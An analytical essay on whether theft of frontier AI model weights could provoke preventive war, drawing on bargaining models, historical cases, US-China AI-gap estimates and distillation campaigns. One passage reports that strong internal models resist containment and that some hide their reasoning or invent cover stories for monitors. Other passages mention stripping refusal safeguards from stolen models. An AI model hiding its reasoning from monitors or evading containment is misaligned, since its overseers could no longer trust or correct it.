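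Doubt about AI could have the opposite effect. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Training a model in a data centre looks much less threatening than putting missiles in Cuba. But a government that had used a powerful model and then learned that its rival had a copy would find it harder to dismiss the danger. Scepticism would therefore probably do less to prevent war after a theft than before the leading country had built a powerful model.

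### States have risked nuclear war before

Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis to support their claim that a state might risk nuclear war over AI. In 1962, the United States blockaded Cuba to force the Soviet Union to remove its nuclear missiles from the island, even though President Kennedy's government knew that the confrontation could end in nuclear war.

The Cuban missile crisis shows that governments will take serious risks despite nuclear weapons, but it is weaker evidence that they would start a war on purpose. Kennedy chose a blockade over an air strike, which gave both sides time to find a settlement. The crisis was much like the auction Fearon describes, in which each side can try to make the other back down by raising the risk of a nuclear war that neither wants. Fearon accepts that such contests remain possible whenever states care intensely about what is at stake,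 and his examples include Taiwan and Kashmir.

If the leader discovered a theft, it might therefore start a crisis instead of a war. It could put its forces on alert and demand that the follower shut down the data centres running the stolen model. Each might expect the other to give way. With *K* at 5 and the follower's chance about to rise to 0.7, a leader would rationally fight if it thought the chance of nuclear war was below 1.5%. Nobody knows how to measure a risk that small. Two governments that each thought the risk was 1% might be running a risk of 5%.

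Rendall and his co-authors expect AI to make such crises harder to manage. Because AI abilities are so hard to compare, both sides may think that they would win. A state could also confront its rival without knowing that a secret cyberattack had compromised its own forces. Fearon is more hopeful. He argues that if each side suspects that the other has penetrated its systems, neither can be sure that a complicated operation will work, and both should become more cautious. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether governments suspect the intrusion. If the leader had just discovered a theft, it would presumably worry about what else the intruders had reached.

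They disagree more deeply about superintelligence. Fearon doubts that it is useful to define something that by hypothesis nobody can yet conceive of. He asks instead what even a superintelligent system would struggle to do. He argues that if writers may credit it with any power that physics allows, they can imagine endless threats, with no way to protect against them. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They suggest that people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

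The reply shows that Fearon can't rule out a method nobody has thought of, but not that a government could rely on one. A state planning a first strike would have to trust its AI's prediction that an untested method would destroy every one of its rival's weapons, when a single surviving weapon could destroy one of its cities. The uncertainty matters more to the rival, which can fear a new weapon long before its owner is confident enough to use it.

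### Attacks short of invasion

Fearon concentrates on whether AI could help a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival or coerce it over vital interests. A leader worried about a stolen model would not need to do either, and could just fire missiles at the data centres running the model and then stop. Mueller thinks nuclear weapons do much to discourage large attacks of this kind, and that crippling an AI industry as big as America's would take more than a few small strikes. But he is sure that some attacks would be too limited or too ambiguous to provoke a nuclear response, and nobody knows in advance where that threshold lies.

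Nuclear weapons also give less protection to distant or secondary interests. Goldstein and Salib point out that American weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States would not risk its own cities over Ukraine. They expect a state with superior AI to start and win more proxy wars, but still not to invade any nuclear power. If the United States lost the AI race, it could probably still defend its own territory, but it might not be able to prevent Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Fearon also accepts that AI could help a state seize marginal territory, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A theft could therefore shift power over such places considerably, even if neither homeland became easier to invade.

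Some evidence suggests that stable deterrence makes lesser conflicts more common. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, compares pairs of nuclear-armed states and reports that moving from an unstable nuclear balance to a stable one is associated with a 950% increase in the probability of a militarised dispute. Such disputes include threats and displays of force as well as fighting, so most fall far short of war. The usual explanation is that states feel freer to provoke each other when they are confident that neither will use nuclear weapons. If Fearon is right that AI will leave deterrence intact, limited attacks may be one result.

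A smaller attack can be worthwhile even when the leader has less to gain from it. Suppose that a theft would reduce the leader's share of some secondary dispute from 60% to 50%, and that a missile strike would have a 50% chance of preventing this loss and would cost the leader 1% of the stakes. After costs, the strike would raise the leader's expected share by 4 percentage points. If a nuclear exchange would again cost it five times the stakes, the strike is worthwhile only when the chance of an exchange is below about 0.7%. This threshold is lower than the 1.5% for the full-scale war in the earlier example, but a single strike is also much less likely than an invasion to end in a nuclear exchange. Covert sabotage might carry even less risk if the follower could not tell who was responsible.

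Whether the strike stayed limited would depend mostly on the follower. Its government might see the loss of a few data centres as a setback it could repair, or as the first stage of an attack on its nuclear forces, since the same missiles could hit both. Mueller warns that small wars can turn into big ones. The leader would have to guess how likely the follower was to escalate before it fired, probably within weeks of learning about the theft. An error of one percentage point could make the strike a mistake.

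## Whether gradual diffusion is safer than a sudden jump

Catching up slowly through research, hiring and distillation may not be safer than a theft, even though it avoids the sudden shift in power that may make a theft dangerous. The slower route seems safer under Powell's condition, which the 30-point rise in the running example meets when it arrives in one round but not when it is spread evenly over six years. But a leader that can see one year ahead can often see further, and it may care more about where the balance will end up than about how far it moves this year.

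### Small shifts that add up

The game theorist Colin Krainin raised this objection in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017). His model keeps the main assumptions of the earlier work: two states bargain repeatedly, both know how the balance of power will change, and neither can commit to how it will act later. Krainin found that slow shifts can also cause war if they persist, and that the war may start after the shift has begun.

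Extending the comparison from one round to many shows why. Suppose the follower's chance of winning is *p*(0) today and will be *p*(T) after T rounds.

- If peace lasts until then, the follower will be able to secure a share *p*(T)(1 − *d*) of everything from that round on. Seen from today, this is worth δ^T *p*(T)(1 − *d*) of the whole stream.
- The leader can get at most the remainder, 1 − δ^T *p*(T)(1 − *d*), even if the follower gives up everything in all the earlier rounds.
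- War today is worth (1 − *p*(0))(1 − *d*) to the leader.

If war is worth more than the remainder, no peace can last until round T. Rearranging gives

(δ^T *p*(T) − *p*(0))(1 − *d*) > *d*.

When T equals one, this is Powell's condition. The table applies it to a rise from 0.4 to 0.7, with *d* at 0.1 and an annual discount factor of 0.95.

| Time the rise takes | Left-hand side | Above 0.10? |
|---|---|---|
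| None | 0.27 | Yes |
| Seven months | 0.25 | Yes |
| One year | 0.24 | Yes |
| Three years | 0.18 | Yes |
| Six years | 0.103 | Yes, just |
| Seven years | 0.080 | No |
| Ten years | 0.017 | No |

The one-round condition gives no warning about the six-year rise because it assumes that next year the follower will permanently accept what it could then expect to win in a war. With a 0.45 chance of winning, that is about 41% of the stakes. But a follower that expects its chance of winning to reach 0.7 five years later can get at least 49% by avoiding war until then, so it has no reason to accept 41% permanently.

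By this test, a catch-up that takes months is hardly gradual. Spreading the rise over seven months lowers the left-hand side only from 0.27 to 0.25. American estimates of China's lag in AI are also in months. If closing that lag would raise China's chance of winning a war by 30 percentage points, the calculation would change little whether China closed it by theft in a week or by ordinary means in half a year.

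The results depend heavily on patience. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rise would cause war only if it took less than about three years, but with a factor of 0.99 it would cause war even if it took 31 years. *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems* (Krainin and Wiseman, 2016) models any number of countries whose military strength changes partly by chance. In this model, if the countries are patient enough, war is inevitable and quickly spreads to all of them.

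Patience also affects how well Krainin's objection answers Powell's doubt that economic growth shifts the military balance fast enough to cause war. Suppose the follower gains one percentage point a year. With a discount factor of 0.95, the condition fails however long the rise lasts, because each year of delay reduces the present value of the follower's future share by more than the extra point adds. With a factor of 0.99, the condition holds if the rise is expected to last at least about 28 years. Governments that face elections every few years are unlikely to be that patient, so Powell's doubt about ordinary growth is probably still justified. His doubt is less reassuring about AI, where the whole shift might take only a few years.

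A slower shift does much more to prevent war when fighting would be more destructive. If war would destroy 20% of the stakes instead of 10%, the 30-point rise causes war if it takes one year but not if it takes two. But if war would destroy more than the 37.5% limit found earlier, speed makes no difference. Whether a shift is sudden or gradual therefore matters most when leaders expect a war to do fairly little damage.

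### The price of a gradual peace

The seven-year rise avoids the condition for war only because the follower can make concessions in advance. At today's balance, the leader could expect to keep at most 64% of the stakes. To make the leader willing to wait, the follower would have to let it hold about 93% for seven years, after which the leader's share would fall to 37%. In the model, the follower would willingly accept this because it would lose more in a war. A real government seems unlikely to concede nearly everything in dispute to a rival it expects to overtake soon.

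Without such payments, slow shifts are much more dangerous. Suppose that each year the follower insists on the share it could win by fighting that year, and leaves the leader the rest. The rise from 0.4 to 0.7 would then have to take about 47 years for the leader to prefer peace. This figure isn't a forecast, but it shows that gradual shifts are safer mainly because the extra time makes bargains between the two governments possible.

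Krainin's point about timing follows from the same arithmetic. Suppose the follower gains one point a year for five years and then a little over six points a year for the next four, which again takes it from 0.4 to 0.7. At the outset, the steep part is far away, so the left-hand side for the whole nine years is only about 0.04. After five years, the peak is four years away and the figure is 0.108. The leader waits until then to fight because the follower could previously offer it enough to make another year's delay worthwhile. AI progress that started slowly and then sped up would produce this pattern, so a few peaceful years of diffusion would not show that diffusion was safe.

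### Who controls the pace

Krainin's result seems to contradict the finding, mentioned earlier in connection with Finland and the Golan Heights, that a series of small concessions need not lead to war. That finding comes from Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996). In his model, two states divide territory, and the territory each holds now determines its chance of winning a later war. One state makes a demand in every round, and the other accepts it or fights.

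Peace holds because each demand is small. In the simplest version of the model, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory. Suppose war would cost the conceding state a tenth of the territory's total value over time and the discount factor is 0.95. The other state can then demand only half a percentage point of the territory in each round. If territory had no effect on military power, it could demand ten points at once. The conceding state resists large demands because they would weaken it in later bargaining, but it is never better off fighting a war over half a point.

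A gradual shift can be peaceful and still ruin the leader through these concessions. In the simplest version, they continue until the leader has nothing left, which would take 120 rounds if it began with 60%. Fearon finds that the long-run result depends on how strongly territory affects the odds of victory. If a small gain in territory makes victory much more likely, the state that starts out weaker loses everything or nearly everything. If gains matter less, the concessions stop at a rough balance.

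The two results differ because they rest on different assumptions about who controls the shift. In Fearon's model, power moves only when one state gives something up, and that state can stop at any time and fight with odds that have barely changed. In Krainin's, power moves regardless of what the states agree. Chip sales and access to a hosted model fit Fearon's model, because the leader can sell a little more each month, watch what happens and stop. Hiring, published research and the follower's own discoveries fit Krainin's. Distillation falls between the two, since the leader can make it harder but has so far been unable to stop it.

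Fearon also considers concessions that come only in fixed lumps. A state that cares a lot about the future may go to war to avoid giving up even the smallest lump, because the loss of bargaining power would be permanent. This happens only if its rival is so dissatisfied that it would rather fight than accept the existing division. When the two states convert resources into military power equally well, neither is that dissatisfied if they are roughly equal or if one is overwhelmingly strong, so the risk of war arises when the imbalance is moderate. Many people would call the present gap between American and Chinese AI moderate, although the model is about the whole military balance.

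### When nobody knows how fast the follower will catch up

In the argument so far, both states know exactly how the balance will change. In practice, the leader has to guess when the follower will catch up. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) models this uncertainty. In each round, a state that lacks a new military technology has some chance of acquiring it, and the balance shifts as soon as it does. The chance depends on the state's technical skill and on how good it is at spying. The chance is at least as high after a rival has the technology as before, because the state then knows that the technology can be built and may be able to steal it.

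In this model, a shift in power causes war only if it exceeds the combined costs of war and is likely to come soon. In the running example, suppose the follower has a fixed chance each year of acquiring an AI model that would raise its probability of winning from 0.4 to 0.7, and that until then it would concede everything to keep the peace. With a discount factor of 0.95, the leader fights if the yearly chance is above about 14%, which means an average wait of about seven years. War is worth 54% of the stakes to the leader. Waiting is worth up to 59% if the yearly chance is 10%, but only about 50% if it is 20%.

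The follower's yearly chance of success usually grows as it makes progress, and Bas and Coe show that the leader may choose to wait. Because war is destructive, it makes sense to put it off until the follower is close to success, even though the follower may succeed first. Suppose the yearly chance is 5% for three years and 20% after that. The leader waits three years and then attacks if the follower hasn't yet succeeded. There is about a 14% chance that the follower succeeds during those three years, and Bas and Coe call such a follower lucky.

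A follower can lower its risk of being attacked by hiding its progress. If the leader could watch every step, it would know when the follower was about to succeed and could attack then. If it sees nothing, it must spread its estimate over many possible dates, and the chance it assigns to any one year may never be high enough to justify a war. Slow, visible progress could therefore be more dangerous than a secret theft.

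### The end of the American nuclear monopoly

Bas and Coe use this reasoning to explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before the Soviets had an atomic bomb. Senior officials in President Truman's administration seriously considered an attack. Historians usually explain their restraint by the material cost of such a war or by moral objections. The United States had sent most of its troops home, had few bombs, and did not know enough about the Soviet nuclear programme to destroy it with a limited strike.

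Bas and Coe argue that the United States was so unprepared because its leaders thought they had time. It could have built up its forces from 1946 to 1948, as it did in about two years after the Korean War began. Intelligence agencies expected a Soviet test by 1953 and saw only a low chance of one in 1951 or 1952, but the test came in 1949. The agencies had little information about the Soviet programme and did not know how deeply Soviet spies had penetrated the American one.

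The evidence fits this account, but it also fits the older ones, as Bas and Coe acknowledge. A government that had ruled out preventive war because of the losses it would bring would also have had no reason to prepare for it. Still, the case shows how sudden gains made through theft may not be the most dangerous. Spying helped the Soviet Union finish its bomb before the Americans thought the danger was close, which shortened the period in which they might have attacked.

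The Soviet government was also careful during the dangerous period between acquiring the technology and being able to use it. It delayed its test until it had enough material for more bombs, because the Americans would learn from the test that their monopoly was over. A follower that had stolen a model would have the same reason to hide it until the model was working in its armed forces.

### Diffusion that led to war

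Muskets spread through New Zealand in the early nineteenth century without any such restraint. European ships called first on the northern coast, where Māori tribes traded for firearms and then attacked tribes further south that had none. The fighting lasted almost 30 years and, by some estimates, reduced the Māori population by more than a quarter. Earlier wars between the tribes had been short and local, with few deaths.

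Bas and Coe think the armed tribes launched these attacks preventively, because they expected European traders to reach their rivals soon and wanted to use their advantage while they had it. Opportunism would also explain much of this behaviour, since muskets made raids easier and victory brought captives and land. Under either explanation, muskets took decades to spread through the country, but the arrival of a single ship could completely change the balance between two neighbouring tribes. AI could likewise spread gradually across the world and still cause sudden changes between particular rivals.

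War can also break out before anyone has the technology. Bas and Coe's example is the Six-Day War of 1967. Israel was much closer than Egypt to a nuclear weapon, which gave Egypt a reason to attack first. Some recent historians believe Israel saw Egyptian troop movements as preparation for an attack on its nuclear programme, and struck to prevent it. Other historians dispute this, and Bas and Coe use the account to illustrate their argument without endorsing it.

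Their model suggests that such early wars should be rare, because states seldom know what the next technology will be, and most new technologies change the balance only a little. The danger is greater once someone has shown what a technology can do. By the 1960s, for example, Israel and Egypt had watched several other countries acquire nuclear weapons. A leader that publicly demonstrates a powerful AI model removes the same uncertainty, because both the leader and its rivals then learn how much power would shift if the rivals caught up.

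### A follower that never catches up

Diffusion shifts the balance only if it changes the gap between the two countries. Suppose the follower always acquires each new ability six months after the leader. Both countries' models keep improving, but the follower's chance of winning stays at 0.4. The cumulative condition can't hold in this case, because its left-hand side is never above zero.

A follower that learns mostly from the leader's published work and released models tends to stay behind, because it can't copy what the leader has not yet made. This is probably the best argument for thinking ordinary diffusion safer than theft. It fits Powell's result for a stable balance, and Krainin and Wiseman likewise find that peace is easier to sustain between countries of equal strength, or where something preserves existing inequalities.

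However, the balance of power can shift even if the follower's lag in months stays the same. As AI speeds up research, each month of lag represents more progress, as it does in AI 2027. If AI made research ten times as fast, a follower that had been nine months behind would have to cut its lag to less than one calendar month to keep the gap in progress from growing. Ordinary diffusion would probably not be that fast, so the leader would pull ahead even if the follower copied it as promptly as before. The follower might then have the same reason to fight or steal that the leader has in the other examples.

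How much this matters depends on whether further progress in AI adds to military power. If a model only needs to be good enough to find a way into a rival's networks, another year of research might add little, and the follower's chance of winning might barely change even as the gap in ability grows. But if each advance brings new weapons that the follower can't counter, a fixed lag would become more and more dangerous. The steady-lag argument is therefore much stronger if progress is slow or levelling off than if it is rapid and self-reinforcing.

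### What a theft takes away

A single theft interrupts a steady lag, perhaps only briefly. The follower gains on the leader when it puts the stolen model to use, then falls back as the leader releases better ones, so the balance of power shifts twice instead of staying constant. If the follower could steal every new model within weeks, the lag would become steady again, but shorter. The balance would shift after the first theft, and later thefts would keep it at the new level. The leader would have most reason to fight over the first successful theft, or over one that followed a long period of good security.

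Theft also leaves the leader less time to respond. It can meet a slow challenge by strengthening its own forces or finding new uses for its own models. Bas and Coe doubt that extra arms could make up for a rival's acquisition of a technology as important as nuclear weapons, but a leader facing a slow shift may not need to offset much of it. In the running example, the follower's chance of winning is due to rise by 30 points. To avoid the condition for war, the leader would have to offset about 19 of those points if the rise came at once, about 17 if it took seven months, about 10 if it took three years, and less than one if it took six years.

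A slow shift also leaves more to negotiate about. A follower that is building data centres or training its own models can agree to delay some of them, and the leader can check at least the buildings. A follower that has stolen a model can't return it in a way the leader could trust. Bas and Coe advise powerful states to change the amount of arms they supply to others slowly, so that the states that stand to lose have less reason to attack at once. A leader can follow this advice when it supplies chips and hosted access, but it can't control the pace of a theft.

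The effect of uncertainty is harder to assess. A leader that expects ordinary diffusion does not know when, or whether, its rival will catch up, and this can make waiting attractive. Discovering a theft removes much of that doubt. In the example with a fixed yearly chance, a leader that puts the chance of losing its advantage at 10% a year keeps the peace. If it then learns that the follower has the weights and will be using them within a year, its estimate rises to almost 100%. Waiting is then worth about 40% of the stakes instead of 59%, while war is still worth 54%, so the leader has a reason to fight even though the theft has not yet changed either side's military strength.

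Ordinary diffusion may also produce a smaller total change. A follower that distills a model gets only part of that model's ability, and one that relies on its own research may never match the leader's best unreleased work. The size of the change could matter more than its speed. A rise from 0.4 to 0.5 would stay below Powell's 11-point threshold even if it happened overnight, while a rise from 0.4 to 0.7 would cause war even if it took six years.

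Preventing model theft would therefore do most for peace if the follower would otherwise stay a fixed distance behind, or gain only a little. If the follower would catch up within a year or two anyway, and catching up would transform the military balance, better security would only delay the leader's problem.

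## How much power a stolen model would transfer

A theft creates the danger that Fearon and Powell describe only if it greatly changes each side's chance of winning a war. The running example assumes that it raises the follower's chance by 30 points, but a stolen model has no effect until the follower runs it on enough chips, adapts it, and puts it to work in research, industry and the armed forces. The follower would probably lose part of the benefit at each step. Suppose that full use of the leader's best model would be worth 30 points, and that the follower achieves 70% of what is possible at each of the three steps. It then gains about 10 points, slightly less than the 11 needed to meet Powell's condition when war would destroy 10% of the stakes. At 75% per step it gains almost 13, enough to give a patient leader a reason to fight.

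### How far ahead the United States is

A theft can at most close the existing gap between the thief's models and the victim's. In January 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch's index combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) used its own combined measure and estimated in April that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

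Estimates of the gap between Chinese and US models fell in July, when the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in his newsletter, Interconnects, that the gap had shrunk from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reported that Fedasiuk, an analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, thought it was approaching "a matter of weeks". Moonshot had chosen most of the benchmarks it published from areas such as computer vision and agentic tasks, and had included none on cyber operations or very long documents. In a more careful estimate, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), put K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary version of Epoch's index.

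Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. Caixin Global (2026) cites a 2.7% difference between the best American and Chinese models in Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3%. These figures are compatible with a lead of several months. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and the leading models scored about 160 in mid-2026. A model five months behind would therefore score less than 4% lower.

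The gap between American and Chinese models may be widening again. In November 2026 the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, and American developers made their models harder to distil. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months.

Most of these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. A thief instead gains the time it would have needed to build an equally good model itself. From recent trends, scaling01 projected that Moonshot would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview around 23 December 2026. That is about 8.6 months after Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, compared with a gap of about five months when measured backwards from Chinese models' current level. Anthropic's employees had been able to use some version of Mythos Preview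 since 24 February, so a spy who copied it that day would have saved Moonshot about ten months.

The table shows how much each month of the lead would have to be worth for a theft to reach the 11-point threshold, assuming the follower could make full use of the copy.

| Estimate of what a theft could close | Months | Rise in the follower's chance of winning needed per month |
|---|---|---|
| scaling01: Kimi K3, looking back | About 5 | 2.2 points |
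| Epoch AI: average since 2023 | 7 | 1.6 points |
| CAISI: DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 1.4 points |
| Mythos Preview, if stolen in February 2026 | About 10 | 1.1 points |

Nobody knows how much a one-month lead in AI would change a country's chance of winning a war. If each month added two percentage points, a 15-month lead would add 30, which is a lot for one technology that neither side has fully built into its forces yet. If research speeds up, as in AI 2027, each month will matter more.

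### Models that the laboratories have not released

A short lead among released models limits what a thief can gain only if the leader has no unreleased model that is much better. By late 2026 the leader apparently had one. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said both had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones.

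Mills points out that some of the results are public. One of Anthropic's mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, with the help of an unreleased research version of Claude. OpenAI also used an unreleased model to help solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. Unreleased models also caused serious security incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The employees' statements are hard to check, and employees who want their companies to slow down may stress how powerful the new systems are. The mathematics is stronger evidence, although a model can be far ahead in mathematics but less so in skills that matter to an army.

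Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview in February, and the public got a model of about the same ability, Claude Fable 5, in early June. Secrecy therefore added about three and a half months to the lead that outsiders could see. With a similar delay, a visible lead of seven months would really be more than ten. But Chinese developers may also have better models than they have released, so the true gap could be smaller than that.

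The delay could become much longer. According to Mills, people at both companies are debating whether to stop releasing their strongest models and use them only internally, because they can't make them safe enough. Competitors couldn't distill those models, so they would catch up more slowly without theft. A policy adopted for safety could then increase the shift in power that a theft would cause, unless the companies also protected those models much better.

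A model that its makers can't control would also be a problem for whoever stole it. Mills reports that the strongest internal models have been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in tests, and that some hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the people monitoring them. A foreign government would face the same faults without the staff who had studied them. It might confine the model to isolated computers and check all its work, which would reduce what it gained. If it was behind and in a hurry, it might accept the danger instead.

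### Running and adapting the copy

A state that stole a leading model could almost certainly run it. Chinese developers already run very large models, including K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (weights). scaling01 repeats a rumour that Mythos has about 10 trillion. At one byte per weight, a model that size would fill ten terabytes, and a single copy would need about 100 chips with 100 gigabytes of memory each, which is a small cluster for a government.

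Running the model on a national scale is much harder. At 100 chips per copy, 10,000 copies would occupy a million chips. One copy can handle many requests at once, so a follower could do a lot with fewer chips, but its supply would still limit how much work the model did and how quickly. As scaling01 points out, a state in an all-out race or a war would be far better off with a million of the latest chips than with older, slower ones.

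China's deficit in computing power is "large and growing", according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), which blames American controls on exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them. The size of the deficit is harder to estimate than the lead in months. AI 2027 gives China 12% of the world's computing power, but only as an assumption for a scenario. The effects on Chinese companies are easier to see. Interconnects reports that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions to K3, and that its researchers were shocked when Lambert joked that an average researcher at OpenAI might have a few thousand top-grade chips to use. A follower that stole a better model would run it on the same limited stock of chips.

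The American restrictions of November 2026 seem to have worsened the shortage. Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases, but expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all its computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports a delay to Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5. Tencent has also postponed a model, and Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

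These are problems for companies, but a government that considered a stolen model vital could take chips away from commercial users or smuggle more in. Chinese companies have already obtained restricted Nvidia chips through extensive smuggling networks, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In the long run, experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expect the restrictions to give China more reason to develop its own advanced chips. There are signs that this can work. According to Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026), the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, and by the end of June 2026 it was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

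The shortage would also affect some uses much more than others. A few hundred copies looking for flaws in an enemy's software might do serious damage. Running factories, analysing intelligence for a whole army or automating a national research effort would take far more copies.

Adapting the model would probably be easier than finding the chips. The thief would have to write software to run the weights efficiently on its own hardware, connect the model to its own data and tools, and train it to stop refusing military requests. Chinese developers already do similar work. By July 2026, K3 and Claude Fable 5 were the best models at writing kernels, the low-level programs that determine how efficiently a chip calculates, according to results scaling01 reviews. A thief could therefore use a Chinese model, or the stolen one, to help get the stolen weights running efficiently on unfamiliar chips.

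### What distillation has already transferred

Distillation is the nearest real comparison with a theft of weights, because Chinese developers have had several years' practice at using it to absorb American AI ability. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). In June it accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that this campaign produced more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. Anthropic made the accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two US senators before a hearing on AI (eWeek, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*), so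 it was also making a case for government help.

Lambert estimated that the first 16 million exchanges contained between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. At the same rate, the Alibaba campaign would have yielded 270 billion to 720 billion. CNAS compares Lambert's estimate with the 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek is thought to have used in an important stage of training its R1 model, in which the model learns to imitate high-quality solutions.

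Distillers do more than copy answers. CNAS describes four uses of a stronger model:

- writing new training material;
- revealing its step-by-step reasoning, which developers try to hide;
- removing errors and duplicates from existing data;
- grading the weaker model's work while it learns by trial and error.

The last of these could become more valuable as tasks get harder, because judging whether someone has correctly translated a large program into another programming language takes far more ability than checking a sum. A thief who held the weights could do all four without fake accounts, usage limits or the risk that the developer would notice and cut off access. But the thief would have to supply the computing power, whereas a distiller uses the American company's.

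How much distillation has helped Chinese developers is disputed. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic estimates that the American lead would be close to 18 months without distillation, instead of six to nine, which implies that distillation saves Chinese developers nine to 12 months. CNAS thinks that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to put so much effort into something that didn't help. But it accepts that nobody can measure the gain directly. Someone would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders have neither the model nor the data. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming, perhaps because those skills are easiest to distill or because Chinese developers care most about them.

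Kimi K3 became the main test case. Lambert argues in Interconnects that distillation contributed at most a relatively small part of its ability, and that Moonshot had solved many of the same problems as OpenAI and Anthropic with far fewer resources. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, also said that distillation could not explain K3's performance. His view carries some weight because OpenAI would benefit if people believed the opposite. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes a middle position in *On Kimi K3*, writing that distillation from Claude clearly contributed but was "nothing close to the whole story". He adds that K3's preliminary score on Epoch's index was exactly what one would have expected from earlier Chinese models.

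If Lambert and Ball are right, Chinese developers are skilled enough to get a lot out of stolen weights, but they also need them less because they could soon build something similar. If Chhabra's estimate is right, China's position depends heavily on access to American models, so China would gain more from a theft, especially now that American companies are restricting that access.

K3 was much weaker at cyber operations than its general scores suggested. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American government institutes that test AI models, tested it on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. The institutes also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The best American models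 turned about 20 of them, on average, into attacks that could run any program on the target computer, while K3 turned none of them into such an attack.

The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests that distillation may explain the weakness, because copying a model's outputs transfers its abilities unevenly. American developers also train their public models to refuse many requests for help with cyberattacks, so a distiller would collect few good examples. The institutes switched off these safeguards on the American models to measure their full abilities, and a thief with the weights could remove the safeguards too. A theft would therefore probably add most to a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, where distillation has added least. That ability matters more to armed forces than web design, at which K3 excelled.

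Even here the gap is a matter of months. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the UK institute found two earlier Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading American models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025, this gap was six to ten months.

### Why stolen weapon designs have disappointed their thieves

Spies have long stolen military technology, but getting it to work has often been harder than stealing it. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), the political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue, against the common view, that a rising state can no longer close a military gap quickly by copying the leader. They argue that this was possible before the First World War, when imperial Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* and challenged British superiority at sea. A century later,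 China was still struggling to build fighters to rival America's, despite reverse engineering and cyber espionage.

Their explanation is that weapons have become exponentially more complex. In a modern fighter, many very small problems can each make the aircraft unreliable or defeat its purpose, and engineers can find them only through long experience. Software makes this worse. In War on the Rocks' *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?*, they cite an error rate of 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, a fighter with several million lines would have tens of thousands of defects, which take a long time to find and correct. A stolen design doesn't include the experience its makers gained by correcting such defects.

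A stolen model would avoid much of this difficulty. Someone with the complete plans of a jet engine still has to learn to make one, whereas a model's weights are the finished product. An exact copy does what the original does if it runs on suitable hardware with the right supporting software. Copying the weights takes no special alloys or precision machine tools, and the copy includes whatever the model's makers learned from failed experiments, even though the thief can't tell what that was.

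The model can also help its thief, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggested, whereas an aircraft cannot. It can explain unfamiliar code, write the software needed to connect it to other systems and look for the kind of defects that Gilli and Gilli describe. According to CNAS, MiniMax already claims that one of its models was the first to assist in its own training.

But the argument about complexity applies again when the follower tries to turn the model's work into weapons. Even if the model designed a better missile, the follower would still have to build it, test it in bad weather, manufacture it in quantity and train soldiers to use it. Gilli and Gilli wrote before AI could do much of this work, so they may overstate how long it takes now. Even so, a stolen model would do least to shorten the steps that involve factories, test ranges and people.

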